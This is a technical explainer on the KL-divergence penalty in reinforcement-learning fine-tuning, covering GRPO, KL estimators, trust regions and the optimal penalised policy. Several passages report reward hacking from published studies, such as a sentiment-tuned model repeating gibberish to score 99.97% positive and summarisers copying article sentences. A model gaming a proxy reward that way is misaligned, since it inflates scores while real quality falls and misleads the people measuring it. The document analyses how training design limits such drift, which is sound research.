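# The KL penalty in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: exploration, drift and adaptive regularisation

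## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a stage of training that adjusts a working generative model so that its outputs score better on some measure. By then the model has learned from a very large body of text or images, and often from worked examples of the behaviour its developers want. It now learns from its own outputs instead of copying more examples. A person or a program scores each output, and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Many versions of the method also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Developers usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another.

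### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible answers, which researchers call the policy.

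In each round of training, the policy generates one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch. A scorer gives each output a number, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next round samples from the changed policy. Image generators can be trained the same way. They turn random noise into a picture over a series of small steps, and different noise gives different pictures for the same prompt. A scoring model can then rate each picture on how well it matches the prompt or how much people would like it.

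When quality is a matter of taste, developers usually train a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage and trained a reward model on their choices. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, the result of the check serves as a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

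Either way, the number is a proxy reward because it captures only part of what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while true quality falls. In an extreme case, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a language model using a classifier's rating of how positive a text is as the reward, with nothing to keep the model near ordinary English. For every prompt they printed, the model gave the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and its outputs averaged a score equivalent to 99.97% positive. The run also shows mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on a few kinds of output when many would be equally good.

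### The penalised objective

The standard remedy changes what training maximises:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is an output that the policy $\pi$ samples for it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and samples. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning. The KL term is the policy's average divergence from that copy, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence counts against reward.

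The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets each nat of divergence from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, and for summaries of news articles they set $\beta$ to 0.1, so ten nats of divergence offset a gain of one standard deviation in reward. For any positive $\beta$, the exact optimum of the objective is the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward, so $\beta$ also determines where training would end up if it ran for ever.

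Classical reinforcement learning has less need for a KL penalty. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a classical agent starts from random behaviour, whereas a pretrained model starts with many abilities and can lose some of them through drift (movement away from the reference, useful or harmful).

A large coefficient $\beta$ helps preserve the reference model's abilities, but it heavily penalises outputs that the reference rarely produces, including any better ones that training has yet to find. Lowering $\beta$ makes those outputs easier to reach, but it also leaves more room for reward hacking, loss of earlier abilities and reduced output diversity.

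### The advantage and GRPO

Raw rewards make a poor training signal. If nearly every answer to an easy question earns 1, another correct answer to it is hardly news, while a correct answer to a hard question is. Algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a sampled output scored than the average for its prompt. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimate that average with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network. Their Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

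$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5.) In the simplest version, every token receives its answer's advantage, so the update raises the probability of the whole correct answer, including any clumsy steps, and lowers the probability of the wrong ones, even where their steps are sound.

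Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a correct answer more weight the rarer it is. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, so a single correct one would get an advantage of about 7.9. The variant Dr. GRPO omits this division. Lambert notes that this removes a bias towards questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, but may reduce learning from hard questions where only one sample succeeds.

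If the four answers are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero, so that question contributes to the update only through the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the reference model.

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

which is the average, over outputs drawn from $p$, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Reverse KL, KL(policy, reference), averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL, KL(reference, policy), averages over the reference's. The penalty in the objective above is reverse KL. That suits the training loop, because the policy's samples are already to hand, and scoring them under both models gives an estimate without a sum over every possible text.

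Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

- Reverse KL: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.
- Forward KL: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

If training continues until B has almost disappeared, reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats. Forward KL grows without limit, because the reference still produces B half the time and the policy almost never does. The reverse KL penalty for dropping one of two equally good outputs is therefore bounded, which matters for diversity.

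Reverse KL gives a much larger penalty than forward KL when the policy makes a rare output common. If the reference in the example instead gave B a probability of 0.001 and the policy raised it to 0.5, reverse KL would be 2.76 nats and forward KL only 0.69.

### Exploration is not the same as entropy

The policy learns only from outputs that it samples. If it gives an excellent proof negligible probability, it will in practice never sample that proof, so the proof will earn no reward. Exploration means producing outputs that the reference model rarely produces, to test whether they earn reward.

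Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is a convenient measure of which problems a policy can solve by repeated sampling. If the policy solves a problem on 1% of attempts, pass@4 is about 4% and pass@64 about 47%. A GRPO group of four will therefore contain no correct answer to reinforce about 96% of the time, and a group of 64 about 53% of the time. A penalty that holds the policy's probabilities near the reference model's tends to keep the success rate on such problems low.

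A comparison by Shao and colleagues shows why moving away from the initial model matters. They tested two methods that train on correct sampled answers, one sampling from the initial model throughout and the other from the policy as it changed. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two did about equally well early on, but the second was clearly ahead later. They suggest that the samples differed little at first because the policy still resembled the initial model, then diverged as training went on.

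Entropy measures how random the policy's output is. It is the average of −log π(y), which is zero if the policy always gives the same output and 0.69 nats if it chooses evenly between two. A policy can have high entropy and still explore badly, for instance by rewording the same wrong argument in many ways. It can also explore well and then settle into low entropy after finding a good answer.

In their sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues tried replacing the reference penalty with an entropy bonus, with a target of 30 nats. The outputs now varied but were still gibberish, and their average score was about the same as without the bonus.

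The reference penalty in fact contains an entropy bonus, as rewriting the definition makes plain:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. In the first A-and-B example the two terms are −0.325 and 0.693, which sum to 0.368. Minimising the divergence favours varied output, but only among outputs to which the reference gives reasonable probability. That second term is what a bare entropy bonus lacks.

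### The trust region, a separate constraint

Most of these algorithms also limit how far the policy may move in a single step. Writers often confuse this limit with the reference penalty, but it has a different purpose. A training program commonly takes several gradient steps on each batch of outputs, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it.

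The correction is accurate only when the two policies are close. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weighted objective matches the true improvement in value and slope where the two policies coincide, and only approximates it elsewhere. Maximising it is safe within a small neighbourhood, called the trust region. The boundary can be a limit on total variation, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. A limit on KL divergence also works, because the square of the total variation is at most half the KL.

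PPO and GRPO approximate the trust region by clipping. With a clipping width of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has grown by more than 20% since the batch was sampled. *TROLL* (2025) instead enforces a KL limit directly, by replacing each token's distribution with the nearest one within a fixed divergence of the old policy's.

The trust region moves with the policy, while the reference model normally stays fixed. In the earlier example, the reference model produces output B once in a thousand samples. If B's probability may grow by at most a fifth per step, it can still reach one half in 35 steps without leaving the trust region. By then the divergence from the reference has risen from zero to 2.76 nats, and the reference penalty applies to all of it.

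GRPO's objective contains both a clipped ratio to the old policy and a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Lambert, who calls this double regularisation, points out that developers often run PPO and GRPO with one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues made a single update after each round of sampling, with $\beta$ at 0.04, so only the reference penalty had an effect in their run. DAPO, a later recipe based on GRPO, takes 16 steps per batch, so clipping can take effect.

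Notation and terminology do not reliably distinguish the penalty towards the reference model from a penalty towards the previous policy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) writes a penalty towards the previous policy as $\beta$ times a KL divergence, exactly like the reference penalty. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust-region regulariser as a penalty towards "a fixed reference policy" and then names the previous policy as a typical choice of reference. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "divergence regularization" to mean control around the policy that generated the samples. The safest way to tell the penalties apart is to check which model the formula compares the policy with, and whether that model changes from one batch to the next. From here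 on, "KL penalty" means only the penalty towards the reference model.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than large language models. Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others developed KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*, with a fixed copy of the pretrained network as the prior. They note that Ψ-learning, one of the methods they built on, had instead used the previous iteration's policy as the prior, which is the trust-region idea.

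They first tested the method on melodies. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of composition, such as resolving leaps and repeating motifs. Before fine-tuning, 63% of the network's notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. Afterwards almost none did, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone, with no prior, drifted so far that the pretrained network gave its notes about the same probability as random notes.

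The method worked less well on molecules. Jaques and colleagues saw that the model could exploit the reward by repeating the symbol for nitrogen or writing an endless chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties to the reward. With these penalties, the share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model favoured simple, carbon-heavy strings. They attribute this partly to carbon's high probability under the pretrained network. A penalty for leaving the reference model gives little protection against shortcuts that are already highly probable under that model.

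Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to human preferences and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They wanted the KL term to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent. For these tasks a controller adjusted $\beta$ to hold the divergence at a target. In the positive-sentiment task, labellers preferred continuations from the model tuned with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time. In the simpler task that used the classifier as reward, they plotted reward against divergence and found that higher reward came with higher divergence and less natural text.

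The penalty did not stop subtler exploits. When Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers, the policy copied whole sentences from news articles 98% of the time, and labellers preferred the result to the human-written summaries on 84% of articles. Hurried labellers probably rewarded copying because it is quick to check for and usually accurate. In a blunter case, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty in force, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the instructions had told labellers to rate lowest. The penalty kept this text in natural language, but it had no bearing on whether the goal was a good one.

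By 2026 some developers had dropped the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as models trained without one. He also reports that in TMax, a training recipe for agents that he co-developed, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version set $\beta$ to zero. Lambert gives two reasons for the shift. Verifiable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, and in long tool-using sessions, training breaks when the model drifts from the policy that generated the samples, rather than from the reference model. The trust region is meant to limit that kind of drift.

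## How the divergence is estimated and enters the update

The coefficient β multiplies an estimate of the divergence, and its effect depends on which estimate the code uses, where that estimate enters the calculation and how the algorithm scales the rewards. Two developers who both set β to 0.04 can therefore penalise drift quite differently.

### Three estimates from one sampled token

No program can sum over every possible text. An exact figure for a single position is within reach, but it needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and storing those for every position of every answer takes a great deal of memory. Most programs therefore use only the token that the policy happened to sample. If $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ is the ratio of that token's two probabilities, the common estimates are

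$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

In the blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) explained why k2 is a good estimate despite being biased (wrong on average). He also explained how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low, which leads to k3.

In the earlier example, the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.368 nats.

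| Sampled token | How often | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| B | 10% | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average | | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |

So on average k1 and k3 are correct, while k2 is almost a quarter too low. The k3 estimator adds only ρ − 1 to k1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples.

That extra term reduces the noise when the two models are close. If the policy gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005 nats. k1 estimates it with a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the divergence, while the standard deviation of k3 is below 0.001. At 0.9 and 0.1, k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

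### In the reward or in the loss

Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times k1 from the reward. The algorithm then treats the penalised reward as a fixed number for each sample. GRPO instead adds β times k3 to the loss, the function that gradient steps reduce, and differentiates that term.

These are different operations, because the policy affects the average estimate in two ways: it determines which tokens turn up, and its probabilities appear inside the formula. For any estimate $k$ of a single token's divergence,

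$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]$$

Placing the estimate in the reward gives only $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$, and differentiating it as a loss gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$ for each estimate, assuming the tokens come from the current policy.

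- **k1.** The reference model is fixed, so ∇k1 = ∇log π. Its average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. The expected gradient is zero, and the penalty adds only noise.
- **k2.** Here ∇k2 = log(π/π_ref) ∇log π, and its average is exactly the gradient of reverse KL. The estimate with the wrong value has the right gradient.
- **k3.** Here ∇k3 = (1 − ρ) ∇log π. The 1 drops out as it did for k1, which leaves −Σ π_ref ∇log π. That is the gradient of forward KL.

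If the adjustable parameter in the example is the log-odds of A, ∇log π is 0.1 for token A and −0.9 for token B. The gradient of reverse KL is then 0.198, and a training step moves against it, back towards the reference model. When the estimators are used as losses, the expected gradient is 0 for k1, 0.198 for k2 and 0.400 for k3.

The pull from k3 can also be weaker than that from reverse KL. For the earlier output that the policy raised from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, reverse KL has a gradient of 1.73, while k3 as a loss has a gradient of only 0.50. In these two examples, at the same β, GRPO's penalty opposes abandoning a common output about twice as strongly as reverse KL does, but opposes promoting a rare output less than a third as strongly.

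Using k3 as a loss also changes the policy that training converges to, from the reverse KL solution to the forward KL one. For two outputs that the reference model produces equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β at 0.1, the best policy produces the worse output about once in 22,000 samples under the reverse KL penalty and about once in 21 under forward KL. Tang and Munos confirmed in a small simulation that training with k3 as a loss converges to the forward KL solution. For language models, they found that using the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the divergence is large.

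Placing k3 in the reward is worse still. In the example it gives 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202, which pushes the policy away from the reference model. This happens because k3 is never negative, so it penalises even token B, which the policy now produces too rarely. When B appears, k1 gives it a bonus of 1.609, whereas k3 gives it a penalty of 2.391.

### Measured effects on training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on competition mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and made one update per fresh batch.

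| Estimate and placement | Gradient in the A-and-B example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward produced better models than the other. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%).

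The cause of the gap is uncertain. Raising β lowered scores under both versions, so at equal β one version could score higher simply because it penalises less. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and forward KL during training, but could not explain the gap with either. However, another test supports their interpretation. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and at β = 0.1, models trained this way with either k1 or k3 also outperformed those trained with k3 only in the loss. On a code-reasoning task, training without a penalty worked best.

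Results from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, also fit the derivation. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimates as losses on whole sequences, and only k2 trained stably. With k1, the policy drifted as if there were no penalty. With k3, the gradient spiked, which is unsurprising because ρ for a whole passage is the exponential of a sum over all its tokens.

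### The weight missing from GRPO's penalty

According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only when the tokens come from the policy being scored. Otherwise, its average is neither the forward nor the reverse KL divergence. GRPO uses the ratio $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to correct its reward term for tokens from the old policy, but does not correct the penalty.

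Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive regularised policy gradient (RPG), a family of losses with the weight in place. For GRPO, the repair is to multiply k3 by $w$ and differentiate the product. This matters even when the policy has not yet moved. At that point $w$ equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, so

$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=k_3\,\nabla\log\pi+(1-\rho)\,\nabla\log\pi=-\log\rho\;\nabla\log\pi$$

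The result is the reverse KL gradient. In the example, −0.202 and 0.400 add up to the correct 0.198.

RPG scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a longer context, it reached 52% on the 2025 exam, compared with 47% for the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model. Those runs also used a new clipping rule and periodically updated the reference model, so the corrected penalty can account for only part of the gain.

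### Later tokens

The weight corrects the gradient at one position, but a token also influences everything written after it. An opening phrase may be nearly as likely under the reference model as under the policy, yet lead into an argument the reference model would almost never write. A token-by-token loss penalises the phrase only for its own small divergence. Tang and Munos say such losses give at best a partial derivative of the divergence between whole texts. The full gradient multiplies ∇log π for each token by the sum of k1 over that token and all later ones. Putting k1 in the reward produces this sum.

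Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, dispute that the full gradient is desirable, because it penalises each token for the divergence of the whole remaining answer. In their experience, this does not help when answers are long and rewards are reliable. They recommend a token-level penalty in the loss, with a corrected gradient. Their method scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, but it also used a moving reference model, so the result does not establish that the token-level penalty is better.

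To reduce noise, they also propose an estimator, implemented in the code, that calculates the divergence exactly over the $k$ most probable tokens at each position and samples one token to represent the rest. This keeps both the value and the gradient unbiased without storing the full vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, calculate the divergence exactly over the full vocabulary at every position and sample only the preceding text.

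### Normalised advantages change the coefficient

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation applies to the rewards but not to the penalty in the loss. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. A reward of 1 or 0 then has a standard deviation of $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the update balances

$$\frac{r-p}{s}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac1s\Big[(r-p)-s\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big]$$

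The factor 1/s in front sets only the size of the step that the question contributes. Within the brackets, the coefficient that weights the divergence against the reward is $s\beta$. This is 0.5β for a question with a 50% success rate and about 0.1β for one with a success rate of 1% or 99%. With the β of 0.04 from DeepSeekMath, these values are 0.02 and about 0.004.

The weaker penalty on hard questions, which might help exploration, falls to 0.1β only when groups are very large. In practice, many groups contain no correct answer, and the penalty then acts alone at full strength. Averaged over all groups, the effective coefficient at a 1% success rate is about 0.15β with 64 answers per group and 0.58β with four.

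Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the stated β is the penalty's actual weight relative to the reward. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO with the same β therefore doubles the penalty relative to the reward on questions the model answers correctly half the time, and raises it by a larger factor on harder and easier questions.

The division also complicates the advice to put the penalty in the reward. If all the answers in a group are correct, their penalised rewards differ only by β times their estimated divergences. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, and the smallest coefficient produces advantages as large as the greatest. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show more generally that normalisation makes GRPO maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$, so subtracting the penalty beforehand changes the objective. Their method, FRPO, calculates the advantage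 from the original rewards and only then subtracts the sum over later tokens:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i,j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i,j})}$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is token $j$ of answer $i$. Three Qwen3 base models were trained on mathematics, and the table gives their pass@16 percentages on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, in that order.

| Penalty | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
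| None | 26 / 17 | 29 / 34 | 53 / 27 |
| k3 in the loss | 27 / 18 | 47 / 51 | 51 / 22 |
| In the reward, before normalisation | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| FRPO | 27 / 20 | 41 / 42 | 64 / 45 |

On the largest model, FRPO was far ahead, and it also led on the other four benchmarks. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss penalty did better on both AIME exams. The theoretical case for penalising tokens for later divergence is therefore strong, but the results are uneven.

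Shah and colleagues got their best results with the penalty in the reward, but they used algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, so their results are consistent with the collapses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons for developers, recommends placing the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the weighted form of k3. This is sound for leave-one-out advantages or Dr. GRPO, but risky for GRPO itself. It also recommends reporting the estimate and its placement along with β, which is good practice for any algorithm. It adds that the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss over tokens differently.

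### Penalising the path to an image

The divergence is harder to estimate for image generators, such as diffusion and flow-matching models. For each intermediate image between noise and picture, the network in a flow-matching model outputs a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the pixels should change next. The probability density of a finished picture is a sum over every path that could have led to it, which is impractical to calculate. Without that density under either model, k1, k2 and k3 cannot be calculated.

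The individual steps are tractable. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, write each step of a randomised sampler as a draw from a normal distribution. The network determines the mean, μ for the policy and μ_ref for the reference model, and the sampler fixes the variance σ², which is the same for both. The log of the ratio between two such densities at a point $x$ is $(\|x-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu\|^2)/2\sigma^2$. Averaging over the policy's draws leaves $\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma^2$. Both samplers start from the same noise, so the divergence between their complete paths is the sum over steps:

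$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{path}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\frac{\|\mu(x_t)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t c_t\,\|v(x_t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2$$

The second form holds because the mean of each step is linear in the velocity $v$, with the sampler's settings collected in the weight $c_t$.

This sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the final images. It equals that divergence plus the average divergence between the paths that lead to a given final image, and that average cannot be negative. A small path penalty therefore guarantees a small KL divergence between the final images, but a large penalty doesn't imply a large one, since the policy may reach the same distribution of images by different paths.

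The bound needs randomness in the sampler. As σ shrinks, the weights grow without limit, and for a deterministic sampler the path KL is infinite wherever the velocities differ. A plain squared velocity difference still controls something in that case. Start both models from the same noise and follow the two images. The gap between them grows through the difference in velocities and through the reference field's own tendency to spread nearby images apart. If that field changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then over a unit of time

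$$W_2^2\le e^{2L}\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t)-v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t)\|^2\,dt$$

where the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the pictures of one model to obtain those of the other. Fan, Shen and colleagues built a fine-tuning method around Wasserstein regularisation in 2025, and ADRPO, a method that sets the penalty sample by sample, uses a velocity penalty as well. The constant $e^{2L}$ can be enormous, so the bound justifies the form of the penalty better than any particular β.

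*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) describes including the KL penalty, summed over steps, in the reward before calculating the advantage. With GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the penalty together with the reward, as it does for text.

### Regularising the images themselves

In October 2026, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, proposed adding a term that depends on the finished pictures. They keep the velocity penalty for stability. For each prompt, they also compare the policy's pictures with one another and with pictures from the reference model, and add a bonus to each sample's advantage. In their main version the bonus for a picture $x$ is

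$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|^b-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\|x-y\|^b,\qquad 0<b<2$$

Each image receives a bonus that increases with its distance from the policy's other images and decreases with its distance from the reference model's images. The bonus comes from the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions using only samples. The calculation uses the generator's compressed representation of each image, with eight reference images per prompt. A second version compares the means and covariances of image features, and a third rewards only visual variety.

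Passaro and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, composing scenes as described and rendering legible text. They first tuned β for an existing method, RAM, which uses the velocity penalty alone. Because reward hacking worsens as training continues, they compared models at the first checkpoint to reach a given reward. This test is fairer than most because it gave the baseline its best chance at every reward level.

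On the scene task, only one of RAM's four coefficients reached the highest reward, 0.96, in all three runs. At that reward, its images had a diversity score of 0.174 and a drift of 120, measured as a distance between image features. The three new versions scored 0.193 to 0.225 on diversity, with drift of 111 to 114. On text rendering, the MMD version had a drift of 125, compared with 137 for RAM's best setting, and about the same diversity. The extra calculation added 3–9% to the time per training step.

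The new term improves the tradeoff between reward and diversity but does not eliminate it. The model's diversity score on the scene task was 0.302 before fine-tuning, and even the most diverse fine-tuned version had lost a quarter of that by the time it reached the target reward.

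## What a fixed coefficient rewards and what it blocks

If training measures reverse KL exactly and uses the raw rewards, the coefficient β determines a single best policy for each prompt, which can be written as a short formula. The formula shows how far an output's probability can rise above its reference probability because of its reward. Whether training reaches this policy also depends on which outputs are sampled during training.

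### The best policy for a given coefficient

For one prompt, the objective is a sum over outputs:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a constant that multiplies the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

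$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every output, the log of π(y)/π_ref(y) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. To prove that no other policy does as well, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as

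$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)\big]$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence, which is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and leaves a rule for their log-odds, the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

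At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the log-odds between two answers equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by the coefficient β. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the reference model's probability ratio, whatever the value of β. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference model's mix of them, although trained models often concentrate on far fewer.

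### How rare an answer can be

With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the same rule applies to correct answers as a group against wrong ones. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The table gives the best policy's success rate and its divergence from the reference model. These figures and the other worked examples below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

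| β | Best success rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.145 | 50% | 2.74 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.43 |
| 0.04 | Almost 100% | 6.91 |

The change is abrupt because β appears inside an exponential. Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 makes success usual instead of occasional, but lowering it much further makes little difference to the optimum. Dymetman shows that the optimum's divergence from the reference model can never exceed minus the log of the reference success rate, here 6.91 nats. This is the divergence of a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

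Correct answers can reach a 50% share if their reference probability is at least roughly $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 1 in 150 at β = 0.2, 1 in 22,000 at 0.1 and 1 in 72 billion at 0.04. A coefficient of 0.2 therefore keeps correct answers below a 50% share on many hard problems, even with unlimited training. At 0.04, any correct answer that a training run could plausibly sample is above the threshold.

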